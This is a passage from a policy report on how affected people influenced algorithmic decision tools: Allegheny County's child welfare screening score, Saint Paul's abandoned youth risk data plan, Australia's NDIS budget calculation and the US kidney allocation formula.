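| LASSO, a form of regression that drops uninformative variables, replaces the old method | It was more accurate | Developers |
| Scores above 17 trigger a default investigation only if a child is under 16, and scores under 11 a default of none if all children are at least 12 | The county wanted to steer decisions without dictating them | County officials |

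Call screeners are the only people outside the technical and management teams whom the county credits with a change. The developers left the current allegation out of Version 1 because they thought the model should estimate long-term risk from a family's history and the screener should judge what the caller had just said. The screeners wanted one score to reflect both, and the county wrote that it "yielded" to them. The change is clearly documented, because the county records who asked for it, what the developers preferred and why they gave way.

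Eighteen of the 21 screeners answered a survey in early 2017, and half of those were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Thirteen occasionally saw scores that looked wrong, and two more saw them frequently. One screener explained that the tool could not detect when a family was already improving with help from services. Three who did not use the score said they had formed their recommendation before running it. In an earlier survey, screeners had suggested that the intake office should have tested the tool before the launch, or that they should at least have had a say in its design. With 18 replies, one person's answer changes a percentage by almost six points, but the survey reached most of the screeners. Nobody seems to have repeated it after Version 2, so it is unknown whether the new variable improved the screeners' opinion of the tool.

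The county also credits its evaluators in general terms. Hornby Zeller Associates had recommended open communication, benchmarks, more support among staff and fixes for technical faults, none of which is a change to the model. Stanford University's evaluators finished their report in March 2019, when Version 2 was already running, though they may have shared results earlier.

The county credits no change to families. It says it removed public benefits data because of a mismatch in the data, though poor parents also have good reason to resent a score that counts their use of welfare. If the meetings influenced any decisions, the most likely are two that concern race. The county left race out as a variable, and it stopped trying to predict new reports partly because reports are the most racially uneven step in the process. People had raised racial disparities at the meetings, but the county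 traces neither decision to anyone who attended, and the developers had found that race did not improve accuracy. The county's claim that feedback influenced the project is true of the screeners' feedback but unproven for everyone else's.

### What families said when researchers asked

In 2018 two of the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, took part in workshops in the United States with 83 people affected by child welfare agencies, including families in the system, agency employees and service providers. The New Zealand design centre Toi Āria was a partner. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) report in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* that distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to participants' discomfort with algorithms. They recommend greater transparency and better communication.

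*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides by co-author Chouldechova (2020), illustrates the discomfort with participants' reactions to a scenario about a young mother. They approved of offering her support such as home visits. They felt threatened by the statement that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and more threatened when the figure was four in five. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could respond by no longer scoring mothers like her, or by scoring them without mentioning it. The second response would make families more comfortable by telling them less, contrary to the transparency that Brown and colleagues recommend.

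Those workshops asked about particular design choices, because the researchers were working with an agency that was developing a model. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked without an agency and asked whether such models should exist at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents the system had affected, and most of the others were caseworkers, administrators, lawyers and service providers. Several parents had also trained as advocates, and some workers had been under investigation themselves. Two workshops were for parents only, so that they didn't have to criticise the system in front of its employees. Leaders of a parents' organisation helped run these two.

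Each session began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion about what an ideal system would aim for and the pros and cons of prediction. At the end, everyone wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system. In the survey, 19 of 32 people disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one trusted agencies to make unbiased decisions. Parents feared more surveillance of poor, Black and Latino families, and workers feared being blamed if they overruled a high score and a child then came to harm. A minority thought that a model with the right data could reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way.

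Many of the alternatives would have used the data to evaluate the child welfare system instead of families. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that six past cases show six times the child welfare agency failed to help. On this view, the records could reveal which services work, which offices remove the most children, and which reporters make groundless complaints. The six cases could also mean that a home is dangerous, and the records alone can't settle which reading is right, but scoring only the family assumes the second. Participants also proposed a tool to tell teachers and doctors, who must by law report suspicions, when a family needs a service instead of a report. Others would have spent the money on housing, smaller caseloads and better training, and a few would have abolished the system.

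Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models. Their participants came mostly from New York and California, so they were not judging Allegheny's tool from experience. The researchers found 13 of them through the parents' organisation and the rest through a chain of contacts, which probably favoured critics. They recruited few former foster children, who might weigh the danger of a missed case differently. One participant suspected that the inventors of the models were behind the study and wanted to learn how to answer objections. They were not behind these workshops, but developers had co-written the research on the earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that, because their study was independent, no agency had any reason to act on what the participants said.

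### The county's evidence and the critics'

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. They found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than existing practice. They argued that every way of screening calls will wrongly bring some families under suspicion, so the tool should be judged by whether it does so less often than staff working without it.

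The developers' study of past decisions supports this comparison. Staff had declined to investigate one in four of the children the model rated at highest risk but had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which 1% led to a placement within two years. The county calls the review independent, but Dare wrote a 2012 New Zealand study with Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and others. The Allegheny approach originated in that study, which Hornby Zeller Associates cite.

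The developers used hospital data, which the agency does not produce, to answer the common criticism that such models predict only what the agency will do. Among children with a placement score of 20, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, against 0.03% of those with a score of 1. The score therefore carries information about harm, even though more than 99% of the highest-scoring children had no such visit. Version 2 is also more accurate than Version 1. If one child who was later placed and one who was not are picked at random, Version 2 gives the placed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 70% for Version 1 and 50% for chance.

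Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 34,000 from after it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the share of children under investigation did not rise, and that investigations more often reached children who turned out to need help. The gap between Black and white children in case openings shrank. But individual screeners did not become more consistent, which was one of the county's goals, and new reports were no less common among children whose cases staff closed without investigating. The county changed other rules at the same time, including the age below which a home visit was compulsory, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

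Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) covers a later period, from October 2019 to March 2021. It uses abuse reports as a comparison because the county must investigate all of them and the score plays no part. The tool and the rules around it raised the chance of an investigation by two percentage points overall, lowering it for low-risk children and raising it substantially for high-risk ones. The racial gap in case openings fell by 92%, compared with 15% for abuse reports. The county also reports that the gap in investigations fell by 32% and the gap in removals from home disappeared, but it marks neither result as statistically significant.

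Two studies by other researchers also found that racial disparities narrowed. One used Allegheny's data with a different method, and the other was a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where a similar model halved the racial gap in investigations. Together they make it unlikely that the tool widened racial disparities, as many workshop participants expected such models to do. There is less evidence against the fear of more investigations, since investigations rose by two points.

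The first evaluation counts the narrower racial gap as a success, but the gap narrowed partly because the county opened cases on more white children. An official who sees an open case as help will welcome that, while a parent who sees it as a threat will think the county has spread the harm more evenly. Most of the outcomes in the Allegheny studies, such as new reports, open cases and removals, come from the agency's own records, and none measures the harm an investigation does to a family that did nothing wrong.

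Critics also object to the data sources, which record therapy paid for by public insurance but not therapy that families pay for themselves. Under Version 1, 47% of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39% of white children. The county replied that public benefits lowered the score for 45% of the families who received them. Version 2 removed the benefits data and most of the behavioural health records, which weakens the objection, but it kept the jail, juvenile probation and child welfare records.

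The tool was still in use in September 2026, when Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense as an aid to call screeners and their supervisors. The page presents the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but Version 2 was built to predict placement, a more specific outcome. In 2019 the county considered showing the score to managers of investigations or using it to replace the state's risk assessment. It promised to involve experts and community leaders in that decision but did not mention parents.

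### The plan that Saint Paul dropped

Saint Paul's plan began as an effort to keep children out of jail. In 2014 the attorney's office of Ramsey County, which includes the city, applied for a grant to coordinate services for young people at high risk of delinquency, and the Bush Foundation gave it $161,847, the Star Tribune reported. The plan included combining data from the county, the city and the schools. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a non-profit research organisation, would analyse the data to find which factors predicted trouble with the law.

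The county consulted residents more ambitiously than Allegheny had. It replaced ordinary public meetings with facilitated conversations in which at least 51% of participants were people of colour and a third were under 24. In the Bush Foundation's *Grantee Learning Log* (2016), the project team reported that young people had felt valued. It also found that people who joined early asked about things nobody had decided yet, while those who joined late felt that everything had been decided. The team resolved to listen to feedback but to "refuse to let a few vocal critics subvert or stagnate the process".

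In spring 2018 the governing bodies of the city, the county and two school districts voted to create a joint board to oversee the data. Laura LaBlanc, co-founder of a group that campaigned for police and court reform, asked the Saint Paul school board to wait until someone had answered questions about the data. The school board voted unanimously to go ahead, and so did the other three bodies.

LaBlanc then called other advocates, among them Marika Pfefferkorn, who had worked for years on the suspension of Black pupils. In Minnesota Women's Press' *When Data Is Misused*, Pfefferkorn explains that any prediction from suspension records would carry over the bias in who gets suspended. The advocates also objected that the police would have access to the database and that the community had no part in governing it. A high school student at one of their meetings realised that the system would have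 rated her a higher risk 18 months earlier, when her family had no stable housing. She thought the rating would not have shown clearly who she was or what she needed.

The resulting Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm grew to more than 20 organisations and 35 other residents. Professional advocates started the campaign and spoke for it most often, although Stapleton and colleagues describe it as the work of parents and teachers, who also took part. The coalition held a webinar and a day-long summit, and worked on a policy brief about other ways to help young people.

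By early January 2019 Mayor Melvin Carter had told the city's Black leaders that he was pausing the project. Anne Barry, the public health official in charge of new listening sessions, was already planning to recommend that the governments drop the data part of the project, according to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* (2019). On 28 January the city, county and school district dissolved the agreement, before the joint board had ever met.

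The link between the objection and the result is unusually clear. Carter said publicly that officials had heard the concerns about the use of data and were acting on them, and the governments did what the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm (2019) had asked for since the plan first became public. In Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019), Barry acknowledged that no one could see a relationship between what residents had said at a consultation event before the vote and what the agreement contained. Careful recruitment had brought in the right people, but they had no control over the legal text.

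Saint Paul's plan was easier to stop than Allegheny's tool for several reasons. Nobody had yet built anything that staff relied on. Elected officials from several governments had publicly backed the plan, and any of them could lose political support over it, whereas a single department ran the project in Allegheny. The coalition also set its own agenda and did not have to answer questions chosen by officials. It is harder to know whether stopping the plan helped or harmed Saint Paul's children. County Attorney John Choi, whose office had led the project, defended early help for children as a way to reduce racial disparities, but no one ever tested whether the predictions would have directed that help well.

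The Ramsey County Attorney's Office later took a different approach to young people who had already broken the law. Its *(Re)Imagining Justice for Youth* (2022) commits the office to sharing decisions with the communities most affected, and the University of Minnesota Medical School (2026) reports that the programme reduced repeat offences. Neither source attributes this approach to the campaign, so the change may have had other causes.

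A newer data project in the Twin Cities is connected to the campaign. Generation Next's *Minneapolis & Saint Paul (MSP) Education Equity Data Hub* lists Saint Paul Promise as one of the organisations leading the hub, which aims to make education data more accessible and fair. Muneer Karcher Ramos of Saint Paul Promise Neighborhood was among those who questioned the 2018 agreement. According to AISP (2026), a University of Pennsylvania centre that supports data sharing between public agencies, the hub has recruited a "youth data crew" through an organisation experienced in paying young people for such work. The crew's task is to make sure the hub's design fits young people's needs.

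## Needs assessments and calculated budgets in Australia's disability insurance scheme

The Australian government is preparing a calculation that will set how much help a disabled person can buy, whereas the models in Amsterdam and Allegheny County helped select people for investigation. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support workers, therapy, equipment and other help for about 750,000 people with permanent and significant disabilities. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme and gives each participant a plan with a budget.

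### Budgets under the current method

Participants currently collect reports from therapists and doctors to show what they need. An agency planner then decides which supports to fund and works out their cost. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, a Guardian Australia article (Lyons, 2025), describes two software tools that already help to draft and cost plans, which planners can then amend.

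An independent review in 2023 heard that this process was inconsistent and unfair. Reports cost money, so participants who can afford good ones have an advantage. In the year to June 2025, participants brought 7,132 new cases against the agency to the Administrative Review Tribunal, 76% more than the year before. The agency's decision changed in 73% of cases. People who go to a tribunal are not typical participants, but the rate of changed decisions is a reason to doubt that planners' judgement protects people as well as critics of the reform suggest.

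The government also wants to spend less than it otherwise would. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* attributes rising costs partly to "plan inflation", the continuing growth of budgets. Participants therefore have reason to suspect that a new way of calculating budgets is also a way of reducing them.

### The independent assessments of 2020 and 2021

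An earlier government had tried to standardise assessment and failed. In August 2020 it announced "independent assessments", in which health professionals contracted by the agency, rather than participants' own therapists, would use standard questionnaires to measure how well a person functioned. The results would help decide who could join the scheme and how much funding they received. The agency consulted on the plan from November 2020 to February 2021, but the questions in its papers were mainly about how to carry out the assessments, because the government had already decided to have them.

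Disability organisations campaigned against the planned assessments. They argued that a stranger could not understand a complicated life in a few hours, and that the real purpose was to cut costs. Bruce Bonyhady, the agency's first chair, warned of "robo-planning", a term that recalled Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. In July 2021 the minister, Linda Reynolds, abandoned the plan after state and territory ministers refused to support it. The states help pay for the scheme and must agree to its most important rules, so they could block the plan. Bonyhady co-chaired the 2023 review, which also recommended a standard assessment, but one that looked at the support a person needs.

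### A new tool and a leaked briefing

Parliament amended the NDIS Act in 2024 so that a support needs assessment and a "budget method" would determine each budget. It left the details to rules that the government would write later. In a text on the new law, available through the freedom of information website Right to Know, the NDIA promised that the government would develop the rules with disabled people, their families and carers. The UN disability convention requires Australia to consult disabled people closely on such decisions.

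In September 2025 the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) obtained a licence for version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), an interview-based tool provided by the University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies. Australian disability services have used I-CAN for about 20 years. According to the NDIA's *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports* (2025), a group of experts with lived experience of disability supported the purchase, but the agency did not report what they advised. The first participants, aged 16 and over, were to start in mid-2026. People with Disability Australia, a national organisation run by disabled people, welcomed the promise of co-design. SBS reported that advocates also urged the government to "come clean" about the details.

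Lyons obtained a leaked recording of a briefing that managers gave to several hundred agency staff in Queensland on 13 November 2025. One director said the system would provide a budget rather than recommend one. The agency's delegate, the official who approves the plan, could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for a new assessment, but could not change the amount. Another manager said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence.

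Disability advocates revived the term "robo-planning". In *'Nightmare scenario for disabled people'* (Lyons, 2025), Greens senator Jordon Steele-John objected that the government would feed an untested assessment into an algorithm that no one could see. The agency replied that the new process was not automated, because trained assessors would conduct the interviews.

The agency and its critics were talking about different stages of the process. A person conducts the interview and chooses what to record, then fixed rules turn the record into a budget. The calculation described so far consists largely of hours, prices and set amounts. These need no machine learning, so it is fair to say the tool is not AI in that sense. The critics mainly objected that nobody could override the result. On that point the Australian plan is stricter than Allegheny County's risk score, which a supervisor can overrule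 by documenting a reason.

### From interview answers to a budget

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, gives the fullest account of the process. The process starts with an interview based on a modified version of I-CAN. An assessor employed by the agency asks about 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care, communication and mental health, and records how much support the participant needs and how often.

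The assessor also completes a questionnaire on the participant's circumstances, including where they live and what unpaid help they get. Some people then need one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for example on epilepsy, wheelchairs or changes to the home. Most of these depend on reports from health professionals, so outside evidence is still used in parts of the process.

Rules then translate the answers into categories of support, of which there are 18. A delegate checks that the assessor's report is complete, and the agency calculates an amount for each category. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's budget fact sheet, *New framework planning*, describes five ways to calculate these amounts.

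| Method | How it produces an amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Hours of support needed, multiplied by an hourly price | Help at home, nursing |
| Relative estimate | Answers place the person at a level of need, and each level has its own funding | Therapy, community activities, help with finding work |
| Quote or benchmark | An approved quote or a standard price | Home modifications, wheelchairs, assistance animals |
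| Policy decision | Officials set the amounts in advance | Behaviour support, private transport |
| Single level | Everyone who qualifies gets the same amount | Specialised driver training |

Suppose a woman with a spinal injury needs 90 minutes of help a day to shower and dress, or 10.5 hours a week. At an invented price of $70 an hour, this help costs $38,220 a year. During the interview she mentions that her sister helps at weekends. The proposed rules include an "informal supports offset", which depends on how frequent and durable unpaid help is. If the assessor counts this as three dependable hours a week, the funded time falls to 7.5 hours and her funding falls by $10,920 a year, to $27,300.

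The agency would then add a default amount for taking part in community life, instead of leaving that amount to a delegate's discretion. It would adjust the amounts if she lived somewhere remote. Money for help at home, therapy and most everyday support would go into a flexible budget, which she could divide among those supports largely as she liked. A new wheelchair would have its own "stated" funding, which she could not spend on anything else. Plans could run for up to five years.

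Under this design, two people with the same recorded needs should get the same budget, and neither would have to pay for many reports. But the budgets can only be as consistent as the interviews. If a second assessor had recorded 8 hours of help a week for the same woman instead of 10.5, the formula, applied correctly, would have given her $9,100 less before any offset.

### Whether a participant can change the figure

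Participants can challenge the answers that go into the calculation more easily than the calculation itself. At the end of the interview, the assessor goes over the information with the participant, who can correct it. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), a participant who thinks the assessment missed something can later ask for a replacement during an internal review. The replacement may raise the assessed needs, lower them or leave them unchanged, so asking for one carries a risk.

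If the review fails, the participant can still go to the tribunal. The department describes the review pathway as unchanged, and the steps do stay in the same order, but the tribunal can currently alter a plan itself. Under the new method it will check whether the delegate applied the rules correctly. According to legal advice that managers cited in the briefing, it could only send a case back to the agency for another assessment. George Taleporos, who chairs the campaign group Every Australian Counts, told Lyons that accountability disappears if only the agency may reassess a plan, even after a tribunal has found it wrong.

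The woman in the example could argue that her sister is moving away, so the sister's help should not count, or that the agency had used the wrong price. She would find it much harder to argue that the default amount for community life is too low for her in particular, because the agency would have followed its rules by giving her the default. That objection would have to succeed while the government was still writing the rules, so consultation on them matters more than it would if a planner or tribunal could make exceptions later.

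### What the co-design group could discuss

The agency's Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group had met since at least July 2025. Its members included participants, disability and carer organisations, and people from the agency's advisory bodies. The NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025) summarises a meeting held a week after the Guardian articles, where agency and university staff presented the I-CAN.

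Most of the recorded discussion was about the interview. Members asked whether the ratings could capture needs that come and go, and what would happen when people who are not autistic assessed autistic people. They worried that some participants would need prompting to give accurate answers. They also asked who was making the tool culturally safe for First Nations participants, and how independent validation would work.

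The budget formula came up only indirectly, even though "budgeting" is in the group's name. Members asked how the agency would combine the three kinds of assessment into scores and who would do it. The notes record no formula in reply, only that information from the assessment would inform budgets and plans. Presenters told the group that the I-CAN was "not a computer algorithm", which reasonably describes an interview but leaves out the calculation that follows. On appeals, members asked how the agency was training staff for reviews, but the notes record no discussion of the tribunal's powers.

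Members also asked for "greater clarity from NDIA about what the group can influence". By then Parliament had fixed the outline of the method, the agency had chosen the tool, and managers had told staff that they could not alter a budget. The main open questions were how the interview would work and how the government would write the formula. The agency's notes record no decision by the group, though they may omit disagreements. By the definition used here, the December meeting was consultation, not co-design.

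It is hard to tell whether criticism led to an apparent change in assessors' qualifications. In the November briefing, a background in an allied health profession, such as occupational therapy or psychology, was "highly desirable but not mandatory" for assessors. At the December meeting, the agency said that all of the first 80 assessors would have such a background or a relevant qualification. Criticism between the two events may have prompted this. But the Centre for Disability Studies already required similar qualifications from most people it accredited to use the I-CAN, so the agency may just have been meeting those terms.

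### The public consultations

The government had started with representative organisations, holding online sessions for them in September 2025 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *NDIS new framework planning*, 2026). A public consultation followed from 23 January to 6 March 2026. The department's *NDIS Rules* (2026) reports 1,518 responses, 1,201 of them from individuals. Just over half of these individuals identified as disabled, and 47% were NDIS participants. That is about 560 self-selected people out of the scheme's 750,000 participants. Most of the 317 organisations that responded were service providers, which know the system well but also earn their income from participants' budgets.

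The department needed eight new rules and consulted on four. These covered the notices participants would receive, how they could spend their money, and which supports would have their own funding. It did not consult on the rules for the assessment and the budget method, which drew most of the controversy, but many people commented on them anyway.

The organisations complained that they could not judge a system whose main parts were missing. Allied Health Professions Australia said in *NDIS Rules* that it was difficult to respond without the full draft rules, and recommended a delay. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026) also objected to the missing details. Carers Australia (2026) supported the intent of the rules but wanted assessments, planning and reviews to include family carers explicitly. Many respondents to the consultation welcomed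 the aim of improving planning.

In August 2026 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reported what it had done with the feedback in *NDIS rules* (2026). Comparing its answers with the new consultation paper shows which requests had an effect.

| What respondents asked for | What the department did |
|---|---|
| Information in more accessible formats | Promised them, and opened the next consultation with plain-language summaries, sign language and explanatory videos |
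| Details of the assessment and the budget method | Published the steps, a draft assessment report and an outline of the funding methods, but postponed the calculations |
| Unpaid care should not determine funding | Said it valued carers and would monitor the effects on them, and kept the offset for unpaid help in the proposal |
| Assessors who understand disability | Passed the comments to the NDIA and said that assessors would be trained and accredited |
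| Clarity about automation and AI | Described the automated processing of claims and promised to set out the budget calculation in the rules |

The clearest documented changes are to how the government explains the system. On several other matters, the department said that it had shared the comments with the NDIA "to help shape their work", so it is unclear whether the agency acted on them. The offset for unpaid care is the most informative case, because respondents had asked for a specific change to the formula. The department may have had a good reason to keep the offset, since a scheme that ignored the help people already have would cost more, but it gave no such reason in its reply.

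The second consultation ran from 19 August to 14 October 2026 and covered the four missing rules. In its consultation paper, the department invited feedback on "how we talk about these rules" before final decisions. On the budget method, it asked what information would help participants understand the calculation. It did not ask whether the hours, prices or default amounts were right, which would have been hard to do while the calculations were unpublished. Answers about replacement assessments could have more effect, because the department asked in what circumstances the agency should arrange one.

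### The delay to April 2027

The largest change that the government credits to consultation is a delay to the rollout. It moved the start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027 to allow time for listening, testing and publishing more details. Respondents had asked for this. For example, OTSi (2026), a society of occupational therapists who work on invisible disabilities, called in February for a delay, full draft rules and an independent trial.

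The feedback probably contributed to the delay, but the original date would have been hard to keep even without it. When the first consultation closed in March, the government had not yet shown the public its proposals for the two central rules. It still had to publish an assessment of their impact and settle the rules with the states. In August the agency was still running mock assessments to test whether the calculated amounts suited participants' needs. The government also announced the delay together with wider changes to the scheme, including to eligibility, that needed new legislation. Because it was not ready, the government had good reason to present the delay as a response to the public.

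Some details changed without explanation. In September 2025 the agency planned to assess participants aged 16 and over, but the August 2026 paper starts with those aged 18 and over. The move to the new system is due to finish by December 2030.

### Whether the tool is valid for setting budgets

The I-CAN's long history is good evidence that it can describe what support a person needs, but using that description to set a budget requires separate evidence. The agency is also modifying the tool and combining it with a new questionnaire and the targeted assessments. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected that nobody had tested the proposed assessment for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. OTSi wanted an independent, public trial that tested the assessment in the real setting of funding decisions.

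In its August reply, the department described the assessment as "independently validated" and also said that testing and validation of the tool were still under way. Both statements could be true if the first refers to the original I-CAN and the second to the new version, which will be used to assess participants.

The agency's tests are meant to show whether people with similar needs get similar budgets and whether those budgets match their needs. The first is much easier to show. If the formula gave everyone in the woman's situation 7 hours of help a week when they needed 10, the budgets would be consistent but too low. To detect that, the agency would have to compare the calculated budgets with a separate judgement of need, such as one by therapists who know the participants, and later check whether people had gone without care. A participant who takes part in a mock assessment can't tell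 from it whether the formula works for others, so publishing the results would matter as much as running the tests.

### The 2026 law and the remaining steps

Parliament changed other parts of the scheme during the consultations, passing the Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill on 19 August 2026, the day the second consultation opened. According to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations*, participants can now ask for an early reassessment of their plan only after a significant and lasting change in their needs or circumstances. Someone who simply thinks their original budget was too low would have to use the review process instead. Participants can still ask for short-term or urgent changes.

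The law also lets the minister set maximum prices for supports. This could affect the new budgets, because the budget method multiplies hours by prices from the scheme's price list. In the example, a cut from $70 to $65 an hour would take $2,730 from the woman's yearly budget of $38,220 without any change to her assessment or the formula. Whether she lost any care would depend on whether her provider also lowered its price. Separately, the NDIA began reducing some existing support budgets on 1 October 2026, as its *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* announced.

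The department promised to publish drafts of all eight rules before the end of 2026, worded to show how feedback had shaped them. It does not appear to have released them by early December. The drafts should give disabled people their first real chance to comment on the formula itself, about four months or less before the first participants move to it. State and territory ministers, whose predecessors stopped the independent assessments, must agree before the drafts can be released.

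## Kidney allocation in the United States: patients and surgeons revise a formula

Unlike disabled Australians, who are still waiting to see the calculation that will set their budgets, American kidney patients saw forecasts for several versions of the formula that decides who is offered a donated kidney, years before any of them took effect. They helped defeat one that many doctors preferred.

The formula is a set of categories and points, not a machine learning model. A committee writes it, the national transplant network publishes it, and a patient with the right figures could work out their own points by hand. This report includes it because its design record is long and public. *Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) follows its revision from about 2004 to 2014. Robinson had co-founded Upturn, a group that works on civil rights and technology, and was teaching a law course on automated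 decisions when some of his students told him they had found a case that officials had handled relatively well.

### How patients get an offer

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States. A non-profit organisation, the United Network for Organ Sharing, runs the system, and the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients analyses the results. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on the kidney waiting list, according to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, while deceased donors provided kidneys for about 11,000 transplants a year. Many of those waiting depend on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood.

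When a kidney becomes available, software checks it against every patient on the waiting list. It excludes anyone with the wrong blood type or an immune system that would attack the organ. It then sorts the rest into categories, such as local children, and ranks the members of each category by points. Hospitals receive offers in that order and may decline them.

The original rules favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As anti-rejection drugs improved, the network reduced the priority for matching, and time on the list gradually became the main factor. This took no account of how long a kidney would work or its recipient would live, although it looked fair. Some kidneys that could have worked for decades went to people with few years to live, and some young patients had to rejoin the list after receiving kidneys that failed early.

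### Ranking patients by years of life gained

In 2003 the network's board ordered a full review, which began with public hearings. A year later it told the reviewers to consider how much longer each patient would live with a transplant. The resulting measure, life years from transplant, was how much longer a patient was expected to live with a given kidney than on dialysis. In a hypothetical case where a kidney would give a 25-year-old 20 more years and a 60-year-old 6, it would go to the 25-year-old.

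The committee later softened the idea. Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues (2010), in *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting*, list versions that worked as follows, with D running from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst:

score = life years gained × (1 − D) + years on dialysis × D

The best kidneys would go to those who gained most, the worst to those who had been on dialysis longest.

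In February 2007 the network held a public meeting on the idea at an airport hotel in Dallas. Robinson described it in a panel discussion published by Hendrix (2023), also under the title *Voices in the Code*. Hundreds of people attended, mostly transplant professionals, but also recipients and living donors. The analysts showed a chart of who would receive kidneys under the old and new rules. The share going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

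The lunchtime speaker, Clive Grawe, was a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with an inherited kidney disease. He had run marathons and followed his doctors' advice for decades, and he was now close to needing dialysis. He argued that the plan would punish him for keeping his kidneys working so long, because he would have had a far better chance if they had failed when he was young.

Robinson also points out that healthier patients, who gain more years of life from a kidney, tend to be wealthier and whiter. Kidney failure is three to four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to care, so a rule that maximised years gained would have penalised many people for having lacked care.

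### Published forecasts

The Scientific Registry tested the options with a simulation program. The program used the waiting list and donated kidneys from a real year, and offered each kidney to patients in the order the option set. It predicted from past behaviour whether the hospital would accept, then estimated how long each recipient would live. By 2012 the committee had reviewed more than 50 runs. Outsiders could propose runs. At a public forum in January 2009, for example, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons asked for a test of a rule giving kidneys from donors under 35 to patients under 35.

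In June 2013 the committee's chair, the physician John Friedewald, showed the board how the main options compared. The figures come from Friedewald (2013), *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*.

| Option | Years of life gained from one year's transplants | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life years, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
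| Life years | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching, plus the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Only the rule for the best fifth | 8,380 | 52% |

In the simulation that Wolfe and colleagues published, the over-50s' share was about 57% under the rules at the time. The last option, which the network adopted, therefore reduced their share by about five percentage points and gained about nine months of life per transplant. The life-years plan would have halved their share and gained more than two years per transplant. These comparisons are rough because the simulations used waiting lists from different years.

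The forecasts had other weaknesses. In August 2009 the committee saw a forecast that the rule for the best fifth would move 1,436 kidneys a year to people under 50. After corrections, the figure was 705. Wolfe and colleagues also warned that the program could not predict how hospitals would change their behaviour. The committee expected that surgeons might accept poorer kidneys for older patients, but attempts to simulate this gave unrealistic results, so the analysts left it out.

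Even so, a chart of kidneys by age group lets a patient without statistical training see what a rule would do to people like them. In Amsterdam, there is no record of benefit recipients advising on the comparable choice, which was how to measure fairness. Robinson thinks everyone should share the cost of such forecasts, because few people affected by a system could repeat the analysis themselves.

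Whoever runs the simulations also gains influence over the debate. Market Designer's *Public comment sought on proposed revisions* (2012) reprinted an email in which Friedewald defended the committee's plan against a rival proposal, partly by noting that nobody had yet simulated the rival. The point was reasonable, but a patient group with no analysts would struggle to get its own proposal simulated.

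### Why the network dropped two plans

Robinson says the network rejected the life-years plan partly because of objections like Grawe's. OPTN's 2012 proposal gives different reasons. Under the rejected plan, a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals said they could not keep everyone on their lists ready for surgery.

Both objections probably influenced the committee's next plan. Wolfe and colleagues record that the committee discussed the effects on different age groups at length in August 2009. Complexity alone does not explain why that plan left so much more for older patients, since a simpler formula could still have sent most kidneys to the young. Grawe's speech did not settle the matter. The network asked the public about life years again in OPTN's *Proposed Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), more than a year after Dallas, and held another forum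 in St. Louis in 2009, where the American Association of Kidney Patients and other patient groups were represented.

People at that forum complained that the system was too complicated and recommended matching by age. The committee's February 2011 plan would offer 80% of kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, and the remaining 20%, the best ones, first to the patients likely to live longest. Many doctors still wanted more benefit from each kidney. The American Society of Nephrology (2011), which represents kidney specialists, wrote that its foremost concern was the maximum benefit to society. *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal*, a doctor's editorial in MDedge, preferred the plan to the life-years version but objected that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones.

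In August 2011 the committee received feedback that age matching would breach the Age Discrimination Act, and after consulting lawyers it dropped the idea. It kept the rule for the best fifth of kidneys.

### Two candidates under the final rule

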